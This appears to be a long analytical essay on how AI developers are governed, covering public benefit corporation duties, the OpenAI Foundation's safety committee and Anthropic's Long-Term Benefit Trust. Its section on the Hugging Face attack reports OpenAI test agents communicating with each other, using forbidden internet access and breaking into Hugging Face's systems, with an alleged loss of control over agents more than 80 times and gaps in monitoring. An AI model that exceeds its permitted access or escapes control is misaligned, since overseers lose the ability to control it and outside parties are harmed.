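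The current sections set no special threshold for removing the duty, so Delaware's general rule for charter amendments applies. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A company can set a higher threshold in its own charter. Dropping the special threshold made the form more attractive, and Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that are listed on public markets or about to be. But unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders can vote to remove a duty that limits their own financial interests, and outsiders have no say in the decision.

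xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has already dropped a similar status under Nevada law. Elon Musk started the company as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023, with the stated purpose of doing substantial good for society and the environment overall. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required an outsider to assess the company's compliance every year, and xAI had to publish a report on its public impact.

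xAI gave up the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, citing CNBC and state filings, reported the change only in the following year. At the time Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, which he accused of abandoning its mission.

xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation for only about a year, and the public didn't learn that the status had ended until long afterwards. Anyone who relied on xAI's legal commitment in the meantime didn't know it no longer existed. It's hard to know whether the status affected what xAI did, since a Nevada benefit corporation has wide discretion anyway.

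### The three rules applied to one release

OpenAI's mission-only rule looks much stricter than balancing because it excludes shareholders' interests. However, OpenAI Group is a Delaware PBC, and section 365(a) requires its board to balance all three interests. A charter that excludes one of them from a whole class of decisions might be a permissible way to settle the balance in advance, or it might conflict with the statute. Delaware's courts have decided very few PBC cases, so it is hard to predict how they would rule.

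This invented example assumes that the rule is valid. A developer has a model ready to release. Delaying it for more safety work would cost shareholders $400 million in lost revenue, but it would cut from 5% to 2% the chance of an accident that does $20 billion of harm to outsiders. The delay would therefore reduce the expected harm to outsiders by 0.03 × $20 billion, or $600 million. The company would have to pay for a tenth of the harm from an accident, so the delay would save it an expected $60 million in liability.

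| Rule | What the directors compare | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders first | $400 million of lost revenue with $60 million of liability avoided | Release |
| Balancing | Shareholders' net loss of $340 million with outsiders' net gain of $540 million, at weights the directors choose | Either |
| Mission only | $600 million of harm avoided with nothing on the other side | Delay |

The figures in the balancing row allow for compensation. Delay costs shareholders $400 million but saves them $60 million in compensation, a net loss of $340 million. It spares outsiders $600 million of harm, of which they would have recovered $60 million, a net gain of $540 million. A director will therefore vote to delay if she counts a dollar of outsiders' losses as at least 63 cents of shareholders' losses (340 ÷ 540 ≈ 0.63). Hart and Zingales's shareholder, who counted a dollar of harm to others as a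 50-cent loss to herself, would vote to release. Section 365(b) would protect an informed and disinterested director whichever way she voted.

On these numbers, the shareholder-first rule clearly favours release, but a board that delayed could cite the company's reputation and future customers, and the business judgment rule would very probably protect it. Outside a sale of the company, then, replacing a shareholder-first duty with a balancing duty makes little difference to what directors can do without being held liable. It has more effect on what they think their job is and what reasons they can give openly.

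The mission-only result assumes that lost revenue does not harm the mission. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic believes this, since both regard revenue as a means of pursuing their missions. A delay also postpones any benefit to the model's users, who are also part of humanity.

If the directors count each dollar of lost revenue as a $1.60 loss to the mission, the $400 million in revenue lost to the delay counts as a $640 million loss. That is more than the $600 million of harm the delay prevents, so a mission-only director should release the model, just as a shareholder-first director would.

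Using the earlier symbols, let *p* now be the reduction in the probability of an accident, and let *m* be the mission lost with each dollar of lost revenue. The shareholder-first rule favours delay when *spH* > *C*, and the mission-only rule favours it when *pH* > *mC*. In the example, the mission-only rule favours delay only when *m* is below 1.5.

The rule doesn't specify *m*, the weight directors should give revenue for its contribution to the mission. It can't sensibly be zero, because directors would then have to accept any delay that reduced risk, however slightly, until the company ran out of money. But if *m* is above zero, directors have to count revenue as a contribution to the mission, even though they were supposed to ignore it as shareholders' money.

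The directors' estimates of the risk matter just as much. If they think the delay would reduce the chance of an accident only from 5% to 4%, the expected gain falls to $200 million, and any *m* above 0.5 favours release.

Two honest directors could read the same test results and vote in opposite ways, and a court would have little basis for overruling either. A director who owns shares, or who has spent years arguing that the company must stay at the frontier, will probably arrive at a higher *m* even when acting in good faith. The choice of directors may therefore matter more than the choice between the second and third rules.

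### What directors do with discretion

Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard think experience with this kind of discretion is discouraging. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), they criticise the idea that directors should give weight to everyone a company affects (its "stakeholders"). They argue that doing so is sometimes just good business, which shareholders would want anyway, and that otherwise directors must weigh one group's losses against another's without guidance on how to do it.

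Bebchuk and Tallarita's main objection is that directors have little reason to protect anyone other than shareholders beyond what is profitable, because their pay and job security depend largely on shareholders. They also think that promising such protection can do harm, because it makes executives less accountable to shareholders and makes laws that would actually protect people seem less necessary.

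More than 30 US states have passed "constituency statutes", mostly in the era of hostile takeovers, which let directors consider workers, customers, communities and others when deciding whether to sell a company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examined what directors did with this permission when the buyer was a private equity firm. Such buyers usually borrow heavily and have strong incentives to maximise financial returns, and earlier research had found that employment at public companies they bought fell by 13% within two years. Directors who cared about workers would therefore have had good reason to seek protections for them.

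The sample covered every such purchase of a public company between 2000 and 2019 that was worth at least $50 million and governed by a constituency statute. It excluded states where companies could opt in or out, and buyers that already owned 20% or more of the company. This left 110 deals in 17 states. The researchers read the merger agreements and the documents sent to shareholders, and recorded what each group received.

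| Group | What directors and executives obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median premium of 25% over the earlier share price |
| Executives | A median of $8.05 million per management team in job-related payments, besides gains on their shares |
| Employees | Terms on keeping jobs in five deals, none of which employees could enforce |
| Customers | One promise, to keep to an existing privacy policy |
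| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing |
| Local communities | Pledges to keep the headquarters in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |

About two-thirds of the agreements also maintained the pay and benefits of workers the buyer chose to keep, typically for a year. The directors were clearly able to bargain, since the median negotiation lasted almost six months and the price or other terms improved in 78% of the deals.

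The sale of the food company Heinz is one of the few cases in which a community got something. The sale agreement included pledges about the company's headquarters and local giving, and the shareholder documents described Pittsburgh as the global home of the brand. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

Bebchuk and colleagues did not compare these deals with sales in states that had no such statute. They argue that the comparison was unnecessary because a law cannot have produced protections that are almost entirely absent. That seems right about the contracts, but some directors may have turned buyers away to protect their workers, and sales that never happened would not be in the sample. They respond that directors who cared that much would also have asked for protections in some of the sales they approved, and hardly any did.

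There are two objections to applying this result to AI developers. The first is that constituency statutes only permit directors to consider other people, whereas Delaware requires a PBC's directors to do so. This difference is smaller than it seems, because section 365(b) protects almost any informed choice. The second, more serious objection is that many directors leave when their company is sold, so they have little reason to care what the buyer does next. A developer's directors expect to stay after a release, and would face investigations and lost customers if it went badly. This gives them some selfish reason for caution that the directors in the study lacked, but only about harm that would also hurt the company.

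### The defenders' replies

Colin Mayer, a professor of management at Oxford, answers the first critique in *Shareholderism versus Stakeholderism* (2020) by arguing that Bebchuk and Tallarita exaggerate how unusual the trade-offs are. Shareholders themselves disagree about risk and about how long to wait for a return, so directors already have to judge between them. Mayer asks readers to compare a policy that brings enormous benefits to workers and communities with one that brings them none but earns shareholders a dollar more. On the shareholder-first view, directors must choose the second policy without hesitation, which Mayer finds unacceptable.

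He also objects that the critics describe the present American system and treat it as the only one possible. Where pay, takeover threats and most corporate law all push directors to favour shareholders, it isn't surprising that a statute permitting them to consider other people's interests changes very little. This is a good reply, but it concedes that a new duty will probably do little by itself. It also implies that anyone who wants different decisions has to change who appoints, pays and removes directors. Bebchuk and Tallarita's argument about incentives supports much the same conclusion.

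Mayer is less convincing when he claims that a stated purpose makes managers' accountability "laser sharp". A promise to benefit humanity, unlike a promise to cut carbon emissions by a certain amount, sets no target that a company can be shown to have missed. In the worked example, it could justify either releasing the model or delaying it.

The two sides also disagree about regulation. Bebchuk and Tallarita fear that companies will use promises to stakeholders to head off stricter laws. Mayer replies that companies devoted to profit lobby against regulation and look for ways around it, so governments will struggle to control them from outside. *On the Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, another reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita, concedes that more inclusive governance will not solve every problem but insists that "doing nothing" should not be an option. This is a little unfair to critics who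 want protective laws, since they are not proposing to do nothing.

Strine agrees with Bebchuk and Tallarita about what the law is, and he criticizes people who pretend that Delaware already lets directors of ordinary companies treat everyone's interests as equal. But he wants the law to change, partly because companies have used their political power to weaken the regulation that once protected workers, consumers and the environment. He points to energy companies that spent corporate money to obscure the harm from carbon emissions. He thinks that if companies can undermine regulation in this way, reformers also have to change companies' purpose and internal balance of power.

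He also argues that duties can influence directors even when nobody can collect damages for a breach. The response to the MPower case shows some sign of this. Greco and Guarnera now advise PBC boards to inform themselves about all three interests and record this in their minutes. A board could follow that advice by inserting a standard paragraph without any real thought. But if a developer's directors are divided, the advice would also give a worried director a lawful reason to insist that the board discuss the danger to outsiders before it votes. In the invented example, she could openly argue for a delay that leaves shareholders $340 million worse off, without pretending that it would pay for itself.

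## Control by a nonprofit: the OpenAI Foundation

The mission-only rule depends heavily on the judgment of the people who apply it. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, chooses those people at OpenAI by appointing every director of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. One of the Foundation's committees can also stop a release. Because a charity has no shareholders, it should be well placed to protect people outside the company, but how well it does so depends on who sits on its board and what they find out in time to act.

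### From nonprofit lab to nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors could earn only up to a set limit, and anything above it would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary's management, which allowed four directors to remove Sam Altman in November 2023.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would fund work in areas such as health care and education. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year. On 28 October 2025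 the company completed a different plan, in which the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the new PBC. OpenAI accepted 20 conditions in return for the attorneys general not objecting.

The nonprofit still gave up a lot. The profit caps disappeared, so if OpenAI makes enormous profits from AI, the nonprofit will get a shareholder's portion instead of everything above the caps. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that fair compensation for this would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. The restructure also ended OpenAI's promise that the nonprofit would govern artificial general intelligence (AGI) once it existed, and the exclusion of AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. For outsiders, the result is much better than the 2024 proposal but worse than the structure it replaced.

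### What the Foundation holds

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company at the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, other investors, and current and former employees held the rest. The Foundation also holds OpenAI's Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors.

The Foundation's power to appoint comes from its Class N shares, so it keeps that power even when the company sells new stock and the Foundation's percentage stake falls. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 came from selling new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

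Shareholders can also dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, although they cannot dismiss more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 22.3% against a dismissal, about 86% of the remaining shares would have to be in favour (66.7 ÷ 77.7). That would be hard to organise, and the Foundation would choose the replacement anyway. But if the Foundation's stake fell to 10%, only 74% of the remaining shares would be needed, and a director who had backed an expensive pause might worry about losing her seat.

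### Does the equity give the charity a reason to want growth?

OpenAI presents the Foundation's stake as an advantage. Before the restructuring, it promised that as the company grows, "so will the nonprofit's resources". The worry is that the Foundation also loses money when its safety committee holds back a model.

The hypothetical release from the discussion of directors' duties shows roughly how large this effect is. In that example, delaying the release cost shareholders $400 million and spared outsiders $600 million of expected harm. The Foundation, with 22.3% of the company, would bear about $89 million of the cost. To justify releasing the model solely to avoid losing that grant money, it would have to believe that each dollar of grants does nearly seven dollars of good. Some charities do claim returns like that, but it's a demanding test, so the Foundation's ordinary shares shouldn't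 distort its decision about a single release very much.

A somewhat lower share price also would not force the Foundation to cut its spending soon. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, which is less than 1% of its wealth.

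The Foundation's warrant is more troubling. It entitles the Foundation to extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares increases with the price above that level. This rewards risk-taking. Suppose a steady strategy would multiply the share price by eight, while a risky one has an even chance of multiplying it by fourteen or by two. Ordinary shares are worth the same on average under either strategy, but the warrant pays out only if the risky one succeeds. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant encourages speed and could bias decisions about releases. However, a month's delay now should make little difference, because the warrant depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years.

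Directors are not supposed to consider any of this in safety decisions, because the mission-only rule excludes "the pecuniary interests of stockholders", and the Foundation is a stockholder. But a director who thinks of the Foundation's future grants as part of the mission could easily consider those interests without noticing.

### The restructuring agreements

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main terms, and Delaware's version is nearly the same.

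The company's charter must include the mission-only rule, which applies to "safety and security issues". As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. The rule covers everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, as well as decisions by the company's board on such matters. It clearly applies to a release after dangerous test results. It is less clear whether it applies to the budget for monitoring internal tests, or to a choice to cut prices and win customers faster than the security team can keep up. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, where the company's interests and the public's can also conflict.

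The SSC belongs to the Foundation. A contract with the company must give it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, including in model development. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. This power matters because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity before it had updated its *Preparedness Framework* with safeguards for models at that level. The SSC therefore had no settled written standard for such a model and had to rely on its members' judgement.

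The company needs the Foundation's written consent for six kinds of action:

- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- changing the part of its charter that states the mission
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N shares
- creating other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- changing its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

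These rights would stop the company's management or investors from quietly taking control away from the Foundation, but the Foundation could still give it up. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to relinquish the Class N shares, and the appointment power and all six consent rights last only as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, so the state would probably have about three weeks to react.

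The company must give the Foundation, free of charge, the people, research access and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore probably insist on having ten engineers to check safety claims for the SSC if it wanted them.

The independence requirement is weaker. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the company's own board decides whether a relationship is compromising.

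OpenAI must also keep publishing its Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This promise goes against commercial pressure more directly than any other commitment OpenAI has made. But it isn't in the certificate, and Not For Private Gain notes that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

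### Two boards with mostly the same people

The Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. OpenAI says it arranged the boards this way to "avoid fragmented governance". A sensible argument for the overlap is that people who sit on both boards should at least know what the company's directors know. The directors who removed Altman in 2023 had trouble finding out what the company was doing.

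But the overlap undermines the power to remove directors. If the company's board neglected safety, nine of the 11 people responsible for dismissing it would be its own members. The two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board would need at least four of those nine to vote with them for a majority. The nine include Altman, the company's chief executive, whom the Foundation is supposed to supervise.

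The overlap also makes the mission-only rule harder to follow. The same directors must balance shareholders' interests with others when they set a price or approve a data centre, but ignore shareholders' interests entirely when they decide safety questions. The agreements require them to take annual training on these duties, which the company's own chief compliance officer gives with outside lawyers.

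The first appointments of 2026 added two more directors with commercial ties to OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Adebayo Ogunlesi, another member of both boards, founded an investment firm that is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund. Not For Private Gain counts six Foundation directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: these three, plus Altman, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo, whose business interests have already come up. They are a majority of the board even now that it has 11 members. Companies often have customers on their boards, and a director who is a customer won't necessarily vote badly. But he is less likely to judge a model's delay purely from the position of somebody who has never used one.

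### Paul Christiano's appointment

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He also helped develop the standard method of training models on human feedback, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

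Christiano joined the SSC and became a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he can hear the directors' discussions. He also remained an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. There he will recuse himself from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusals protect the government from a conflict of interest and don't limit his work on the SSC. But they have a drawback for outsiders, because the government loses one of its leading experts for the work he is best at.

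In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, figures he presents as rough subjective beliefs. He thinks neither OpenAI nor the industry in general is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

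This could matter more than any clause in the agreements. Under the mission-only rule, each director makes their own estimate of how much a delay would reduce the risk, and someone with Christiano's beliefs will usually estimate a large reduction.

*OpenAI Report Card* calls Christiano's appointment the bare minimum and says it looked like public relations because it came soon after the Hugging Face attack. The timing is suspicious, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen someone less likely to embarrass it. The bigger limitation is that Christiano is one member of one committee. The agreements don't bar the SSC's members, apart from its chair, from also sitting on the company's board. Because the Foundation's board gave the committee its authority, it could presumably narrow that authority after notifying California's attorney general.

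### The committee's record on releases

The best evidence that the SSC has any effect comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. He testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

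This is sworn evidence that a committee of the charity has slowed the company down. It's hard to say by how much, because OpenAI has not revealed which models the SSC delayed, for how long, or what the committee was worried about. Kolter's description would fit two three-day delays for paperwork or two month-long delays that cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars.

The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Executives may accept the committee's authority, which would be a great improvement on 2023, or the committee may not yet have asked for anything expensive enough for them to resist. Kolter's testimony predates the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's delay of Astra, so it doesn't cover how the committee behaved in the company's most difficult months.

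### The Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of the committee because the models were still in testing, not up for release. The important decisions were how to run internal tests, whether to monitor them and when to resume them after something went wrong. The SSC's authority covers development as well as release, so on paper these decisions were within its authority, but it can only approve or reject what somebody brings to it.

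OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fairly frank account of why nobody prevented the incident. In late May, an internal team noticed agents communicating and using forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests started again within days. OpenAI already ran automated monitors on much of its other work, but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face's systems.

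The SSC probably knew little or nothing useful before the attack, because if the leaders in charge of the response had not understood the danger, they could hardly have explained it to a committee of part-time directors. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not said what the committee knew or when, and its August account doesn't mention the SSC. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Kolter had made no public comment on the incidents by early September.

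The committee's role after the attack is better documented. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the SSC was overseeing the company's review and that staff were regularly briefing it on new controls and their effects. A week later, the company promised to give the committee the review's results. These statements don't show whether the SSC ordered anything or only received information.

### Did OpenAI break the mission-only rule?

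Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule. It argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable because staff had seen so many signs of it. It also expresses doubt that the SSC has the capacity to supervise the company properly.

The attack shows that OpenAI's safeguards failed, but the rule was breached only if somebody weighed shareholders' money, or some other interest outside the mission, in a safety decision. No public document shows that an executive resumed the tests in July to save money. OpenAI says that people didn't understand what they were looking at, and a rule about which reasons directors may consider can't help people who don't realise that they face a safety decision. Commercial pressure could still have played a part earlier, if nobody had extended the monitoring to these tests because OpenAI wanted to move fast. Finding out would require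 the internal discussions about monitoring from the spring, which are not public.

No board committee can approve every test at a company that runs thousands of them, as a defender of the SSC could point out, but a committee can insist on rules about which events staff must report to it and who can stop a test. OpenAI's reforms suggest that such rules were missing or unclear. The company promised clearer instructions on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

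The company also paused some training of its latest models, at what it called significant cost. The pause hurt OpenAI commercially while it was behind its main rival. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, and in November the company began letting outside evaluators work inside it. These changes are substantial, but OpenAI hasn't said whether the SSC demanded any of them. The published reforms also don't specify which incidents must reach the committee, the gap that mattered most in May and June.

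The number of incidents makes this gap more serious. California's attorney general has named the Foundation as a defendant in a lawsuit over the attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, it would be useful to know how many of these incidents the SSC heard about, and how soon.

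### Who works for the committee?

A committee of part-time directors depends on others to tell it what is happening. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. The Foundation had hired its first full-time staff only in March, mainly for grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

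Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had its own safety researchers, and it doesn't need a research department. But his answer leaves out the Foundation's job of checking the company's work, and makes it harder to blame the shortage of staff on the company alone. The agreements let the Foundation's board decide what support it reasonably needs, so if the SSC has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the board hasn't asked for any.

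The committee has no staff of its own, so it has to rely on the company's employees to be candid. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the SSC and two other oversight bodies, the three deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the company's norms as they understood them. They warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns.

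The letter gives only their side, and a company may have good reasons for dismissing people that it can't discuss in public. Their warning still matters even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. An engineer who has just watched three safety researchers lose their jobs may hesitate to write to a director about a worrying test result. Two or three investigators employed by the Foundation, whom the company could not dismiss, would make the SSC less dependent on employees' willingness to report problems.

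### What must survive a stock market listing

Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026. In September Altman ruled out going public that year, citing safety and alignment, according to Revell (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that by December the company was aiming to list in the first half of 2027 and trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still called 2027 "most likely" on 8 December, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *OpenAI's 'leader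 in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*.

Companies often simplify their share classes before a listing, and investors may press OpenAI to do so. For outsiders, the most important right to preserve is the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors, since whoever chooses the directors can eventually change most other things. The Foundation also needs to keep its veto over new shares that vote on directors, because the veto protects this power. The mission-only rule is in the company's charter and would stay there unless somebody amended it.

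The SSC's approval right is more vulnerable because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and the same nine people sit on both boards. They could agree to narrow the right at an investor's request. The memorandum requires OpenAI to send California's attorney general any material amendment promptly and to give advance notice of material changes to the SSC's authority, but it doesn't give the attorney general an explicit veto over either.

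A listing would also change how easily shareholders could remove directors. A two-thirds vote is harder to assemble from thousands of scattered investors than from a few large funds. But new shares would dilute the Foundation further, and it may sell some of its own to pay for grants. That would reduce both its financial interest in growth and the number of votes it could use to protect a director who had angered investors.

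Going public could help outsiders by requiring OpenAI to publish the contract that defines what its safety committee can approve or forbid. A company that sells shares to the public in the United States has to file its charter and most of its important contracts, as Anthropic did in 2026, although it can black out some terms. Investors would probably demand to read the safety committee's contract, because it describes who can stop OpenAI from selling its best product.

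## Control by an independent trust: Anthropic

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which guards Anthropic's mission, kept its main power when the company's shares began trading on the stock market on 19 November 2026: it can still elect four of the seven directors. But the listing also gave Anthropic's seven co-founders a special share that controls most other votes, and the trust needs further approval to fill one of its four seats.

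The trust avoids two weaknesses of the OpenAI Foundation. It has no financial stake in the company, so it loses nothing when Anthropic delays a model. Its trustees are separate from the company's board, whereas most of the Foundation's directors sit on the board they supervise. But the trust has much less direct power, because its trustees can only choose some of the people who could halt a release, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt one itself.

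### What the trust is for

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into its investment documents in 2021, as a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, it had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, which led to the present trust. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the trust as a group of experts in AI and ethics who gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. As Anthropic's outside counsel, the three helped design it.

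Anthropic explained in 2023 that its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) lets directors protect the public, but gives them no incentive to do so while shareholders alone elect and remove them. It therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, a trust with votes but no money at stake. Bebchuk and Tallarita object that directors favour shareholders because shareholders control their jobs. The trust directly answers this objection by making a majority of directors depend on the trustees for their jobs instead.

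The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law and has the same purpose as the company. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the interests that PBC law requires it to balance.

Anthropic wanted the trustees to focus on extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. For instance, it wanted them to make sure the company's leaders have a reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival gets to market first.

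### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors. Zinner reports that they do this by majority vote, after notifying the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on how many.

Anthropic's executives don't decide who joins the trust or stays on it, so trustees are more secure in their positions than the members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But trustees still depend on each other to keep their positions, and one who keeps raising objections that the others find tiresome could lose their seat within a year.

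Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' role in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). A group that picks its own successors will tend to pick similar people, so the choice of the first trustees may matter for a long time.

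Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health and chairs the trust, was the only one of the five original trustees still serving in late October 2026. *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, lists the other three trustees as former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, national security specialist Richard Fontaine and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. The trust appointed Bernanke in July, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment on 21 October.

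Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety, which supports his view. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, where he has a say in halting releases that he never had at Anthropic. Bernanke has plenty of experience with risks that an industry's own managers failed to foresee, which may be what the trust needs when it chooses directors. That experience is less useful for judging whether particular test results are alarming.

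The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and are independent of its managers and investors, as Anthropic (2026) stated when it announced Bernanke's appointment. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but another could arise. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that Anthropic planned to put 5% of its shares into a fund that could give money to nonprofits. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, those shares would be worth about $75 billion. The original trustees all came from nonprofits. If a future trustee's organisation received a large grant of Anthropic shares, she would have a reason to care about the share price even if she owned none herself.

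### What the trustees can do

The trustees' main power is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic introduced this power gradually, as time passed and the company raised more money, and promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026, so Anthropic kept that promise more than a year early.

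The trust must also receive notice before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which analyzes the charter in force shortly before the listing, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. This notice is valuable because it could reach the trustees before an irreversible step. But the examples concern who controls the company or a model, so they would not obviously cover an ordinary release or an internal test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

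Anthropic explicitly states in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can give advice and choose directors who will vote against a decision, but they can't vote on it themselves. Bilanz therefore probably overstates the trust's power when it describes the trust as able to block important decisions.

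It is also unclear how many important decisions reach the directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on matters such as releasing a powerful and possibly dangerous model. The board can overrule the executives it supervises, but only if it knows what they are deciding. Anthropic has a board committee on safety and risk. A Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, named its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both of them, so directors it chose are at least on the committee that should hear bad news first.

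### Votes and seats after the listing

Anthropic separates the right to vote from the right to share in profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
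| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F | The co-founders' company, which has the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

(Anthropic's Class N shares have nothing in common with OpenAI's Class N shares, which carry control of OpenAI's board.)

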